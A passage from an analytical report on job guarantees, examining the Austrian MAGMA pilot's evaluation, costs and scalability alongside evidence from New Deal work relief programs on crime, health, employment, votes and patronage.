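Participants began with about eight weeks of compulsory preparation, which could include counseling, training and help with applying for health benefits. People who refused it could lose their unemployment benefits. The jobs were voluntary, and anyone who turned one down kept their benefits. Kasy and Lehner, the economists who designed the pilot with the employment service and evaluated it, report that everyone offered a job after the preparation accepted.

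Some participants took jobs with ordinary employers, and the employment service paid all of their labor costs for the first three months and two thirds for the next nine. A new social enterprise hired those who could not find such a job. Both groups earned at least the minimum set by collective bargaining for their occupation and experience. That minimum was around €1,500 a month in 2020, less than half the local average wage of €3,308.

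The enterprise fitted its jobs to the people it hired. Those with other obligations could work part-time, and those in poor health did only the tasks they could manage. Workers restored furniture, sewed, tended public gardens and helped elderly residents. Werner V., a 60-year-old with several degrees who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, documented the history of the Marienthal site with the local museum. Michaela P. was doing office work at a funeral parlor when her employer noticed that she could paint. The parlor gave her a permanent job that included decorating urns.

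During the pilot, 112 people became eligible. Of these, 45 worked at the social enterprise, 22 took subsidized jobs with other employers and 13 found ordinary jobs without a subsidy. The other 32 did not find work, so the 100 percent acceptance rate applies only to people who received an offer.

MAGMA had an end date from the start, so it is a weak test of the security that a permanent promise might provide.

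### Three ways to estimate the effect

The pandemic was disrupting employment everywhere, so simply comparing the town before and after the program would have been misleading. Kasy and Lehner instead made three comparisons, which separate different kinds of effect.

The researchers began with an experiment on the 62 residents who were eligible in September 2020. They sorted them into 31 pairs, matched as closely as possible on gender, age, education, health, migration background, previous benefits and time spent unemployed. They then randomly assigned one member of each pair to start preparation in October 2020 and the other to start in February 2021. They surveyed both groups that February, about two months after the early group was due to start work and just after the late group had begun preparation. Everyone lived in the same town and could expect a job, so the difference between the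 groups should show the direct effect of starting one.

A job program can also affect people outside it, for example by taking business from local firms. To look for these spillovers, Kasy and Lehner used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places that serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the program. They took the 25 municipalities in Lower Austria that most resembled Gramatneusiedl and calculated the weights that best reproduced its characteristics and its unemployment rate over the previous ten years. The resulting formula was roughly:

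Predicted unemployment = 0.49 × Ebreichsdorf's rate + 0.20 × Zeillern's rate + 0.13 × Rußbach's rate + small contributions from four other towns

The estimated effect of the program is the gap between the actual rate and the predicted one. Kasy and Lehner registered the weights before the program started, so they couldn't later pick the ones that gave the best result. They also repeated the calculation for each of the 25 other towns as if it had run the program. If many of those towns had gaps just as large, the gap in Gramatneusiedl could easily be due to chance.

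Finally, the researchers surveyed long-term unemployed people in Ebreichsdorf, Zeillern and Rußbach, who were not offered a guaranteed job. In February 2021 the late starters were still waiting for theirs, so a difference between them and people in the other towns could show the effect of anticipation. A year later, when everyone in the experiment had started, the other towns still provided a comparison group for the program's total effect. This comparison is the least secure of the three because it involved no random assignment and only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns responded, compared with about three quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

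### Effects on participants

The table shows the experiment's results in February 2021. Every measure except income runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the probability that the early starters would do at least this much better by chance alone.

| Measure | Late starters | Early starters | Difference | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | €888 | €1,280 | €392 | Under 0.1% |
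| Economic security | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.4% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Wellbeing in the past two weeks | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 17% |
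| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 61% |
| Trust in other people | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 33% |

These are averages over everyone assigned to start early, including those who did not take a job. If the benefits came entirely from working, the effect on people who worked would be about twice as large.

The evidence on time structure, social contact and purpose is weaker than Kasy and Lehner's summaries suggest. Their policy brief, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), lists large improvements in all three. In the experiment, all three improved, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. An index combining the manifest and latent benefits of work rose clearly, by 0.11, but almost a third of the rise came from the questions about financial strain.

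The questions on social recognition asked whether people felt important to their friends, while those on collective purpose asked whether they felt they contributed to society. Of the two, only recognition clearly improved. Similarly, in the Rohingya trial, work did more for people's standing in their families than for their sense of being valuable to the community.

Only 43 of the 62 participants answered these questions, so the experiment could detect large effects but might easily miss moderate ones. Depression and anxiety, for example, were slightly lower among the early starters, but the sample was too small to tell whether the jobs were responsible.

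Participants also wanted different things from the program. Quinz and Flecker, sociologists whose interviews Kasy and Lehner summarize, found that some were in poor health, had given up hope of stable work elsewhere and were grateful for any job. Others saw the program as a way to improve their skills and leave, and others had stopped looking for ordinary work after a setback and treated the job as a source of fulfillment before retirement. *How job guarantee programmes can eliminate long-term unemployment*, an article from Oxford's economics department, quotes Jennifer, a 43-year-old participant unemployed since 2011, who recalls that before the program "I did not want to leave the house."

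In February 2022, participants still scored 0.13 higher than people in the other towns on the index of work's benefits. Their income advantage had shrunk to about €136 a month, partly because incomes in the other towns had risen. The gains on the index did not shrink along with the income advantage, which suggests extra income was not their only cause. But the program still had two years to run, so the survey can't show whether people felt better after it ended.

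### Trust and status

The jobs made no clear difference to participants' answers about trust, returning favors or generosity, which might have changed if guaranteed jobs strengthen social cohesion. Kasy and Lehner asked them whether most people can be trusted, whether they return favors and how much of a €1,000 windfall they would give to a good cause. The researchers had expected no effect, because such attitudes seldom change within months, and they treat the result as a check on their other findings. Participants who were exaggerating to please the researchers would probably have made themselves sound more generous too.

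The result on trust is limited evidence about cohesion. Kasy and Lehner describe their estimates for these attitudes as precise zeros, but the margin of error for trust was about 0.17 in either direction, so the true effect could have been a moderate fall or a rise larger than the gain in social recognition. Two months is also a short time for a job to change how someone sees strangers. The evaluation did not cover crime, voting or attitudes to government, so it offers no direct evidence on political consent or social stability.

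Early and late starters also rated their own social status almost equally, but the late starters rated theirs 0.12 higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Kasy and Lehner infer that the prospect of a job had already raised their ratings. This is plausible because one of the questions asked whether people expected their status to improve. However, the late starters had also just begun to receive coaching, and the researchers had no earlier survey to show whether people in Gramatneusiedl already felt better about their status.

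### Effects on the town

Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 percent of the working-age population. The fall was larger than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment was also about one percentage point lower than the synthetic control predicted, but roughly three in ten comparison towns beat their own predictions by at least as much, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

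The program does not appear to have displaced ordinary jobs on a large scale. If each program job had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3 to 4.5 percent. Kasy and Lehner calculate that they would have detected such an increase, and they found no systematic rise. They could have missed a smaller effect, such as the loss of one ordinary job for every four the program created. They would also have missed harm to businesses in other towns, such as a furniture restorer who lost customers to the new workshop.

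A guarantee might also discourage people from looking for work. In the standard economic model, unemployed people search until the extra effort is no longer worth the expected gain, which depends on how much better off they would be in a job. As the ninth month approaches, the guaranteed job gets closer, so finding an ordinary one offers less of an advantage. In this model, people therefore search less and find work more slowly than they would without a guarantee.

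People in Gramatneusiedl instead moved into work faster than those in the synthetic control at every stage before nine months. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity suggests that a backstop keeps repeated rejection from demoralizing people and so makes their search more effective. Kasy and Lehner did not test that explanation, and they added this comparison after the program had begun, but the comparison does not support the fear that people would simply wait for a guaranteed job.

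The program did much less to move people into ordinary jobs. Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Subsidized jobs account for more than nine tenths of the difference. Unsubsidized employment rose by only 29 days, from 169 to 198.

### What it cost

A briefing from INET Oxford, an economics research institute, forecast that the program would have no net cost, because a year in the program would cost €29,841 per person and a year of unemployment about €30,000. Spending records showed a net cost. In the version of their evaluation accepted for publication in February 2026, Kasy and Lehner estimate that the program had a net cost of €237 per participant per month and raised participants' income by only €102 a month.

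The June 2025 version, which used figures up to December 2022, found that participants' higher incomes fully matched the program's cost. The newer estimates put those income gains at less than half the cost, so the case for the program depends more heavily on its nonfinancial gains. Costs were highest in the first 18 months and then fell as participants moved into unsubsidized work and claimed fewer benefits.

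### Would cash have done as well?

MAGMA had no group that received the same money without a job. Kasy and Lehner doubt that an income gap of about 30 percent could explain all the differences between early and late starters. But financial strain improved more than any other part of their index, so money probably explains some of the differences.

Kasy also helped run a German experiment that gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, with no work requirement or other conditions. Another 1,580 people served as a control group. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors funded the study. The researchers sorted participants into groups of about 32 people with similar wellbeing, finances and backgrounds, and chose two from each group at random to receive the money.

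Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, sense of purpose by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.43. Recipients also felt more in control of their lives, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Most of the improvement in wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments ended.

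Few people used the money to stop working. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) rules out a change in the employment rate of more than five percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The estimated loss to the government in taxes and social insurance payments was about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 percent of the transfer, though the true loss could be zero.

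The improvement in people's sense of purpose seems to conflict with the claim in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that a basic income does not by itself promote meaning. But the recipients were not unemployed when the pilot began and mostly kept working, so the cash added to whatever their jobs already gave them. They were also aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and the researchers excluded anyone receiving benefits for long-term unemployment. The pilot therefore can't show what the same money would do for the people MAGMA was meant to help.

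Cash worked less well in an American trial than in Germany. The trial paid $1,000 a month for three years and ruled out all but a tiny improvement in mental health. Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments may have done more because each recipient controlled the whole sum, while the American households had three members on average. Germany's stronger safety net may also have helped.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity treats a basic income and a job guarantee as complements. The basic income would give everyone security and the power to refuse bad work, while the job guarantee would provide company, structure and recognition to people who lack them. This is a reasonable way to divide the roles, but neither experiment tested it. Testing it would require a trial like the Rohingya one among long-term unemployed people in a rich country.

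### Could it work on a larger scale?

Gramatneusiedl was an easy place to guarantee work. About 60 people in a labor force of around 4,000 were long-term unemployed, and the social enterprise had to employ only 45 over the whole pilot. If 30 percent of the same labor force had needed jobs, the program would have had to find useful work for 1,200 people. The local museum could have employed only a few of them, and it would have been hard to pay for the jobs from local taxes with so many people out of work.

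Participants also received a great deal of individual attention, with access to social workers, instructors and occupational physicians. Quinz and Flecker conclude that the program's success depended on offering purposeful work suited to each person's health and circumstances. A government trying to expand the program cheaply would be tempted to cut this individual support first. Coverage by CNN and *The New Yorker* may also have helped, since a job in a famous experiment may bring more prestige than the same job in a routine government program.

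Austria has also offered guaranteed jobs on a much larger scale, though to a narrower group. In *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026) examine a program that fully subsidized up to two years of employment for long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. The age limit creates a natural experiment, because people just under 50, who did not qualify, can be compared with similar people just over it. Limits on age and duration make a large program easier to afford, but they take it further from De Schutter's idea of a job as a right that anyone can claim.

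## The New Deal works programs: what they did for workers, health and crime

Unemployment in the United States reached about 25 percent in 1933, and the local governments and charities that had traditionally helped the poor could not keep up. The federal government responded by giving jobs to millions of people at once, far more than the Austrian pilot did. It did not assign those jobs at random, so the evidence about their effects comes from interviews, old records and comparisons between cities.

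### Four agencies

The Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA), which began in 1933, gave states money for work relief and for direct relief, meaning cash or goods with no work required. Local officials calculated how far each family's income fell short of a standard budget, and people on work relief could earn only the difference. *Learning from the New Deal* (Harvey, 2012) reports that they averaged less than $5 a week, when workers in private jobs earned about $20.

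In November 1933 FERA's director, Harry Hopkins, persuaded Roosevelt to set up the Civil Works Administration (CWA), which gave all its workers the same hours regardless of their families' needs. It employed about 4 million people within ten weeks and closed after five months. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) took over work relief in 1935, while state and local governments resumed responsibility for most direct relief. *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2010) estimates that WPA workers earned roughly half the hourly wage that private contractors paid on government building projects.

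The Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC), a separate program, sent young men to rural camps supervised by the Army, where they worked on parks, forests and irrigation.

| Agency | Years | How many people it employed | Pay | Who could get a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FERA (work relief) | 1933–35 | 1.5 million moved from its projects to the CWA | Under $5 a week in late 1933 | People who passed a means test |
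| CWA | 1933–34 | 4.2 million at its peak, or 37% of the unemployed | About $15 a week, later $11.30 | Half from the relief rolls, half from other unemployed people |
| CCC | 1933–42 | About 3 million in total | $30 a month plus food and housing, with $25 sent home | Unmarried, unemployed men, mostly aged 17 to 25 and poor |
| WPA | 1935–43 | 3.2 million at its peak; about a third of the unemployed in the late 1930s | About half the contractors' hourly rate | People who passed a means test |

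The shares in the table count people in relief jobs as unemployed, as officials did at the time. In an interview with Allison Schrager, Fishback described the FERA and the WPA as "kind of like unemployment insurance, but you had to work."

Neumann and colleagues write that eligibility for CWA jobs depended on need, but Harvey reports that roughly half the jobs had no means test. Macdonald (1939), a left-wing critic of the time, also says that half the workers came from outside the relief rolls. About 9 million people applied for the 2.4 million jobs that were open to anyone unemployed. Many soon realized that they were more likely to be hired if they got onto relief, and relief offices filled with new applicants.

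The CWA's managers aimed to give women at least 10 percent of its jobs but reached only 7.5 percent, partly because the law restricted the program's main fund to construction. The CCC excluded women.

The CWA banned racial discrimination in hiring and pay but allowed segregated projects, and local officials often classed skilled Black workers as unskilled. Even so, Black and white workers in the same job category earned the same wage, which angered Southern employers who relied on cheap Black labor. By April 1941 the WPA employed 237,000 Black workers, 16 percent of its workforce, according to Gunnar Myrdal's study of American race relations, *An American Dilemma*.

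### The case against the dole

Direct relief cost less than created work. CWA workers earned about three times as much as people on FERA work relief, and more than a fifth of the CWA's $976 million went to materials and other non-wage costs. The CCC spent more on feeding, housing and equipping each man than on his wages.

According to the encyclopedia article *Works Progress Administration 1935-1943*, Roosevelt thought the extra cost was worthwhile because direct relief, or "the dole", damaged morale and self-respect. He also wanted a quick boost to the economy, and Harvey writes that growing political unrest among the unemployed worried him. Supporters of the CCC likewise hoped that work would keep young men from crime and disturbances.

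Hopkins and his deputy, Aubrey Williams, had a more ambitious aim. Williams proposed abolishing relief for the unemployed and offering them useful jobs that suited their skills, at good wages and without a means test. Hopkins said that the unemployed wanted to get off relief but could find no private jobs, and asked, "where can they turn if they can't turn to their government?" Poor relief had traditionally treated joblessness as a moral failing. Before the New Deal, able-bodied applicants often had to chop wood, mainly to prove they were willing to work, according to GG Archives' *Relief Prior To The WPA*. Some towns made people do such work in public to shame them.

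The CWA came closest to this plan, though nearly half its workers did road work, mostly minor repairs. To passers-by, its crews looked much like the leaf-rakers of earlier relief schemes. Its better projects were less visible. Crews built or repaired about 60,000 public buildings, two thirds of them schools, and a sister program employed 13,000 teachers to keep small rural schools open through the winter.

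### Wages and self-respect

E. Wight Bakke, a Yale economist, studied unemployed workers in New Haven, Connecticut, from 1932 to 1939. He used surveys, case studies, interviews and direct observation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bakke, E. Wight*. People told his team that they had lost their self-respect, their place in the community and their sense of a future. According to an essay in HuffPost, they tried extremely hard to avoid relief, and then to need as little of it as possible. This is some evidence for Roosevelt's view of the dole, and contrasts with the resignation that Jahoda and colleagues found in Marienthal.

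Bakke quotes a WPA worker, also cited by Neumann and colleagues, who said he and others wanted to keep their jobs because they knew people on direct relief who were barely scraping along. He advised, "Know a good thing when you got it." He was talking about money and security, and didn't mention pride in the work.

His remark shows why it is hard to learn about the value of work by comparing people on work relief with people on direct relief. Myrdal notes that work relief usually paid much more. The WPA also selected people officials considered employable, and they were probably healthier to begin with. If WPA workers felt better than people on direct relief, their higher pay or better initial health might explain it. The Rohingya trial avoided both problems.

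Work relief could also be humiliating. The Saturday Evening Post's *Our Ghostly Commonwealth* describes social workers checking whether families had hidden savings or were spending their relief money on cigarettes. The same families might then get a postcard telling them to report for work. In the WPA's final report, which OKGenWeb reproduces, officials concluded that public work and relief should not be combined, and that people able and willing to work should not have to suffer the "humiliation" of going on relief to get a job. If they were right, the means test undid some of the good the job was supposed to do.

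Bakke also noticed that workers came to think of self-reliance as something they achieved together, and to expect the government to provide work and security. People who believe the government owes them a job may be grateful when it provides one, but they also have grounds to protest if the job pays badly or ends. WPA workers did organize, and *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2016) links their political mobilization to the program's ambiguous design, which mixed features of social insurance and public assistance.

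### Relief and crime in 81 cities

In 1939 Roosevelt claimed that relief had struck at the roots of crime because unemployed people no longer had to steal to eat. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Johnson, Kantor and Fishback, 2007) tested this claim in 81 cities that held a third of the US population. It combined data on annual relief spending from 1930 to 1940 with the crime reports that the FBI began collecting in 1930.

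Cities differ in many ways that affect crime, so the researchers mainly compared each city with itself over time. They asked whether crime fell further below a city's usual trend in years when its relief spending was unusually high. They also adjusted for nationwide changes each year and for local conditions such as employment, police spending and the end of Prohibition.

An extra dollar of relief per resident, in 1935 prices, was associated with about 13.6 fewer property crimes per 100,000 people. Since relief spending averaged about $16 per resident and the property crime rate averaged 1,440, a 10 percent increase in relief corresponded to about 1.5 percent less property crime. Johnson and colleagues say the property crime total includes car theft, but their figures for each crime add up to that total only without it. Including car theft would hardly change the percentage.

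Relief was an expensive way to fight crime, at about $7,400 for each property crime prevented, or $93,000 in 2000 dollars. But it also fed people, so crime prevention didn't have to justify the whole cost. Ordinary jobs seem to have mattered more in reducing crime, since a 10 percent rise in a state's employment index was associated with about a 10 percent fall in property crime.

These comparisons could still be misleading. If officials sent extra money to cities where hardship was getting worse, and hardship also caused crime, relief would look less effective than it was. Johnson and colleagues tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that change relief spending but have no other effect on crime. Researchers can then study only the changes in relief that these factors caused, not those that officials made in response to local conditions.

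Very wet weather is one of the instruments they used, because it stopped outdoor work projects. Each month of extreme wetness reduced a city's relief spending that year by about 79 cents per resident. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each such month also added 10 property crimes per 100,000 people. If the rain affected crime only by reducing relief, the calculation would be:

Effect of one dollar of relief = 10 more crimes ÷ 79 cents less relief ≈ 13 fewer crimes

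The method fails if rain affects crime in some other way, for example by keeping burglars at home. Johnson and colleagues adjusted for average rainfall and temperature, but nobody can rule out every other connection. They also used each city's Democratic vote from 1896 to 1928, combined with changes in relief spending in other regions. When spending rose elsewhere, historically Democratic cities got smaller increases than other cities.

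With both instruments, the estimated effect rose to 19.6 fewer property crimes per dollar, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Among individual crimes, only burglary and aggravated assault showed a clear fall. A statistical test gave no evidence that the simpler comparison was biased for property crime, but with such imprecise estimates it could easily miss a bias. The 1.5 percent figure therefore depends on the simpler comparison.

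Johnson and colleagues conclude that work relief reduced crime more than direct relief because it left people less free time. In their main results, a dollar of work relief was associated with 15.8 fewer property crimes, and a dollar of direct relief with 6.0 fewer. But both estimates have wide margins of error, and in the 35 cities with complete records, the reduction was slightly larger for direct relief (20.9) than for work relief (18.6).

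The two kinds of relief also went to different people. Able-bodied men generally could not get direct relief, much of which went to elderly people, blind people and mothers with dependent children. Few of these recipients were likely to commit burglary, with or without an income. Paying unemployed men to stay at home might have reduced crime as much as paying them to mend roads, but governments rarely tried it.

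Chicago's summer jobs program seemed to reduce violence but not theft. Under New Deal relief, burglary and larceny clearly fell, but the main comparison showed no clear overall effect on murder or assault. This fits the idea that relief prevented crime mainly by giving poor people an income. These results are weak evidence about riots or rebellion, which may have different causes.

### Health and the Civilian Conservation Corps

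Relief also seems to have saved lives. *How Successful Was the New Deal?* (Fishback 2016) reviews studies that compare places over time and finds that public works and relief spending lowered several types of mortality. One study that Johnson and colleagues cite links every $13 million of relief, in 2000 dollars, to one fewer suicide. This research mostly measures total spending, so it can't show whether work saved more lives than cash would have.

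The best evidence on individual workers comes from the CCC. Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, traced about 24,000 men who served in Colorado and New Mexico, mostly between 1938 and 1942. They matched camp records to the 1940 census, military enlistment files, Social Security data and death records. They had no suitable group of men who never joined, so they compared men who served longer with men who left sooner. The average stay was just under ten months.

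| Outcome | Estimated effect of one more year in the CCC |
| --- | --- |
| Length of life | About one year longer |
| Lifetime earnings | 5.2% higher |
| Claiming disability benefits | 2.1 percentage points less likely, from an average of 21% |
| Height in early adulthood | About one inch taller |
| Schooling | About 0.17 years more |
| Employment in 1940 | No clear effect |
| Wages in 1940 | No clear effect |

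By 1940, longer service had not helped men find work or earn more, so an evaluator then might have called the program a failure. The difference in survival appeared only after the men reached their mid-fifties. Most evaluations stop after two or three years and would miss benefits of this kind.

But the men who stayed longer may have been healthier or more determined to begin with. In Colorado, Aizer and colleagues found that these men were no taller or heavier than the others when they applied, although they had more schooling. The researchers also used an instrumental variable based on men who left because the government no longer needed them, often when a camp was closing. Their early departure probably had little to do with their character. The estimated effect on lifespan was almost the same among these men, but too imprecise to settle the question.

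Aizer and colleagues also checked their results using Job Corps, a federal training program modeled on the CCC that researchers tested in a randomised trial in the 1990s. They estimated the effect of a longer stay in Job Corps in two ways: reliably, using the random assignment, and by comparing people who stayed longer with people who left sooner, as they had to do for the CCC. The difference between the two estimates measures the bias in that comparison. They assumed the CCC comparison had a similar bias and corrected for it, and their results changed very little.

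This correction works only if young people chose to stay or leave for similar reasons in the 1930s and the 1990s. In both programs, those with more education and those who were Hispanic tended to stay longer, which gives the assumption some support. The researchers also tried assuming that the two programs had the same short-run effects. This second assumption is harder to believe, because Job Corps participants did better in the labor market early on than CCC men.

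Even if the benefits are real, the work may not have caused them. Many recruits arrived undernourished, and the camps gave them regular meals, medical care and vaccinations. The CCC reported that men gained 11 pounds on average. The increase in height came mostly from the youngest recruits, who were still growing. Longer service also made men more likely to move to counties with higher wages and lower death rates. A camp with the same food and doctors but no work might have improved their health almost as much.

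Men who served an extra year were also about 12 percent more likely to appear in Second World War enlistment records. The CCC had already accustomed them to military life. Lazarsfeld thought the Nazi movement had benefited from housing and drilling unemployed men, and the CCC result suggests that such camps can make men easier to recruit in a democracy too.

### Did the WPA displace private jobs?

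Private employers complained that the WPA made it hard to hire workers. In a 1937 survey, state officials reported that some WPA workers were reluctant to take private jobs, and that in 19 states some had refused them. WPA managers investigated such complaints, found few cases and fired the people who had turned down work at the going wage.

Neumann and colleagues studied monthly records from 44 cities between 1933 and 1939. Their model predicts each month's private employment, private earnings and relief spending from the previous nine months of all three. They used it to estimate what happened over the three years after an unexpected rise in relief spending.

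After WPA spending increased, private employment fell and private earnings rose. Each extra month of WPA work came with an estimated loss of 0.66 months of private work in Cleveland, 0.92 in New York and 1.33 in Los Angeles. After direct relief increased, private employment fell and then recovered, with almost no net change.

Neumann and colleagues think that the WPA's security explains the difference. Unlike someone on direct relief, a WPA worker had to give up a job to take a private one, and private employers in the 1930s often laid people off. Of the people on work relief in February 1936, 16 percent stayed on it without a break for the next three years. To attract WPA workers, employers had to offer higher pay, so they could afford to hire fewer people. This would explain why employers struggled to hire even though WPA managers were telling workers to take private jobs.

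The estimates are rough. In one of the researchers' own tests, past WPA spending did not clearly help predict private employment, and a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance more than half the time. Several earlier studies had found that relief had no effect on private employment. None of the 44 cities was in the South, where people particularly complained about the gap between relief wages and private wages.

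Timing may have mattered too. Before mid-1935, when far more people were out of work, private employment rose slightly after increases in FERA and local relief. Employers could still find plenty of workers, and the relief money gave them more customers. This suggests that created work would displace fewer ordinary jobs when unemployment is very high.

The CWA is an exception, because private employment fell after its spending rose even though it operated in the worst period of the Depression. It paid much better than other work relief, so the quality of relief jobs may matter as much as the number of people looking for work. Hopkins and Williams wanted relief jobs to be as good as ordinary ones, but better relief jobs would make it harder for private employers to compete for workers.

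## The New Deal works programs: public approval, votes and patronage

KPBS (2020) describes the WPA's initials on bridges, airports, schools and libraries throughout the United States, and most taxpayers could walk past something its workers had built. Even so, Americans argued about whether the program wasted money and whether Roosevelt's Democrats were using it to win elections.

The usual word for the waste was "boondoggle". In April 1935, shortly before Roosevelt created the WPA, a crafts teacher told a New York City inquiry into relief spending that he taught people to make "boondoggles", meaning handmade gadgets. Newspapers picked up the word, and critics soon applied it to work relief as a whole. Roosevelt tried to reclaim it in 1936, saying that if the country could boondoggle its way out of the Depression, Americans would cherish the word.

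The charge was unfair to much of the WPA's work. Its workers sewed clothes, canned vegetables, cooked school lunches and built hospitals, according to PBS's *Bridge to Somewhere* (2009). But a program that had to find tasks for millions of people was bound to include some poor ones, and critics needed only a few examples. The arts projects gave them several, because some of the plays and writing attacked capitalism and the government. The encyclopedia article *Works Progress Administration 1935-1943* says this ultimately led to the program's demise, which is too strong, since the WPA lasted four more years after Congress abolished the theater project in 1939.

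### What the polls found

Most Americans thought the New Deal cost too much. In Gallup's first published poll, in October 1935, 60 percent said the government was spending too much on relief and recovery, and only 9 percent said too little, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trivial Pursuits* (2012). In later Gallup results reproduced by the online library ibiblio, 61 percent of respondents and 46 percent of Democrats said in December 1938 that the federal government was spending too much overall. Yet when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem in April 1939, 36 percent named unemployment and only 3 percent named balancing the budget.

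In May 1939 Gallup asked people to name the greatest accomplishment of Roosevelt's administration and the worst thing it had done. "Relief and the WPA" was the most common answer to both questions.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief and the WPA were the greatest accomplishment | 28% | 35% | 12% |
| Relief and the WPA were the worst thing | 23% | 20% | 22% |
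| The CCC was the greatest accomplishment | 11% | 8% | 13% |

Democrats were almost as likely as Republicans to name relief and the WPA as the worst thing Roosevelt had done. The parties differed much more in how many people were proud of the program. Roosevelt's own supporters therefore disagreed about its legitimacy. Because Gallup combined relief with the WPA, the answers can't show whether people objected to the work, the cost or the idea of federal aid. Gallup's early samples also included too few poor people, who were the most likely to need the jobs.

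The CCC was much less divisive. Slightly more Republicans named it as the greatest accomplishment than named relief and the WPA, and so few people called it the worst thing that the results didn't list it separately. Gallup didn't ask why, but the CCC's smaller size, its Army supervision or the pay it sent home to families might have reassured people who disliked the WPA.

Useful construction doesn't seem to have won much credit by itself. Only 2 percent of the people Gallup polled named public works construction as the greatest accomplishment, although the New Deal was building large dams and bridges. But some of those who named the WPA may have been thinking of a new school or swimming pool, and Gallup did not compare towns with many projects to towns with few.

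### Did the spending win votes?

People on relief strongly supported Roosevelt. In March 1939, 83 percent of them approved of him, compared with 74 percent of all lower-income people and 35 percent of upper-income people. About two thirds of people on relief said in another poll that they would vote for him in 1940 whichever Republican ran against him. But they were almost evenly split when Gallup asked whether business would do better under a Republican president, with 37 percent saying it would and 38 percent saying it would do worse.

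These figures can't show that relief made people support Roosevelt, because poor people tended to like him whether or not they were on relief. Kantor, Fishback and Wallis (2013), in *Did the New Deal solidify the 1932 Democratic realignment?*, tested whether the Democratic vote in presidential elections rose more over the long run in counties that received more relief and public works money per resident.

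Officials may have sent extra money to places that were already moving toward Roosevelt, or to places where they feared losing. Kantor and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, as Johnson and colleagues did in their study of crime.

They estimate that raising a county's spending from nothing to the average of $145 per resident increased long-run Democratic support by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Roosevelt won the 1940 election by 54.7 percent to 44.8 percent, so he would still have led by about five points if 2.5 points had gone to his opponent instead.

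That calculation may understate how much the New Deal helped Roosevelt with voters, because a comparison between counties measures only the effect of getting more money than other places. It would miss any support he gained everywhere, even in counties that got little, because the government was helping the unemployed at all.

Fleck (2012), in *Why Did the Electorate Swing Between Parties During the Great Depression?*, is more doubtful that the effect lasted. Officials divided money among the states by different criteria from those they used within each state, so similar counties in different states could get different amounts, and Fleck bases his instrument on this. He estimates that spending had a substantial effect on the vote in 1936 but that the effect had diminished by 1940, and he warns against firm conclusions. Kantor and colleagues had newer spending data, which Fleck expected to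 be better than his own, but their estimate is also modest.

Voters who reward a party for helping them may approve of what it did rather than be taking part in clientelism. Caughey (2020) finds that Republicans who switched to voting for Democratic presidents supported New Deal policies much more than loyal Republicans did. At the state level, rising incomes and support for those policies both predicted Democratic gains. This looks more like approval than an exchange of votes for jobs, although people may have come to like the policies because they had received help.

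### Who controlled the jobs

Before 1933, local politicians ran public relief and often used it to win loyal voters. *Politics, Relief, and Reform* (Wallis, Fishback and Kantor, 2006) argues that Roosevelt had a selfish reason to stop this. Families who got relief were grateful to him whoever handed it out, so he gained nothing when a mayor demanded votes in exchange for it. But if newspapers exposed the mayor, voters would blame Roosevelt's program.

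Under FERA, Hopkins could do little about political abuse of relief. Federal grants legally belonged to the states once made, and his main way to punish a state was to withhold further money, which hurt the unemployed. He took over the administration of relief in six states. In North Dakota, a jury convicted Governor William Langer of extorting money from federal employees, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. The CWA was nominally a national program but used mostly the same local staff. One of Hopkins's investigators reported that its operations in Florida were "chock full of politics and petty graft."

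The WPA let Washington approve individual projects. Wallis and colleagues compared how FERA and the WPA distributed money within states and found that the WPA's spending followed the New Deal's stated goals more closely. They note that by the 1950s people seldom complained of political manipulation in public relief. Ordinary fraud was harder to prevent. Padded payrolls were the most common complaint about the WPA, and some developers tried to get relief crews to build streets on their land.

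Relief remained political under federal control because federal politicians also wanted votes. In *Can the New Deal's Three R's Be Rehabilitated?*, Fishback, Kantor and Wallis (2002) studied spending in more than 3,000 counties and found that the main relief programs mostly followed need, with some extra money going where it could help in the next election. How the WPA allocated jobs among the states made suspicion worse. In 1940 its head told Congress that the formula weighted population at 40 percent, unemployment at 40 percent and officials' discretion at 20 percent. Two years later, senior officials told a researcher that they weren't using the formula.

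Senators had resented Hopkins for letting governors choose FERA's administrators. In 1935 they gained more direct influence by winning the right to confirm the WPA's state and regional heads and anyone it paid more than $5,000 a year. The officials they confirmed endorsed projects and decided how many workers each one needed.

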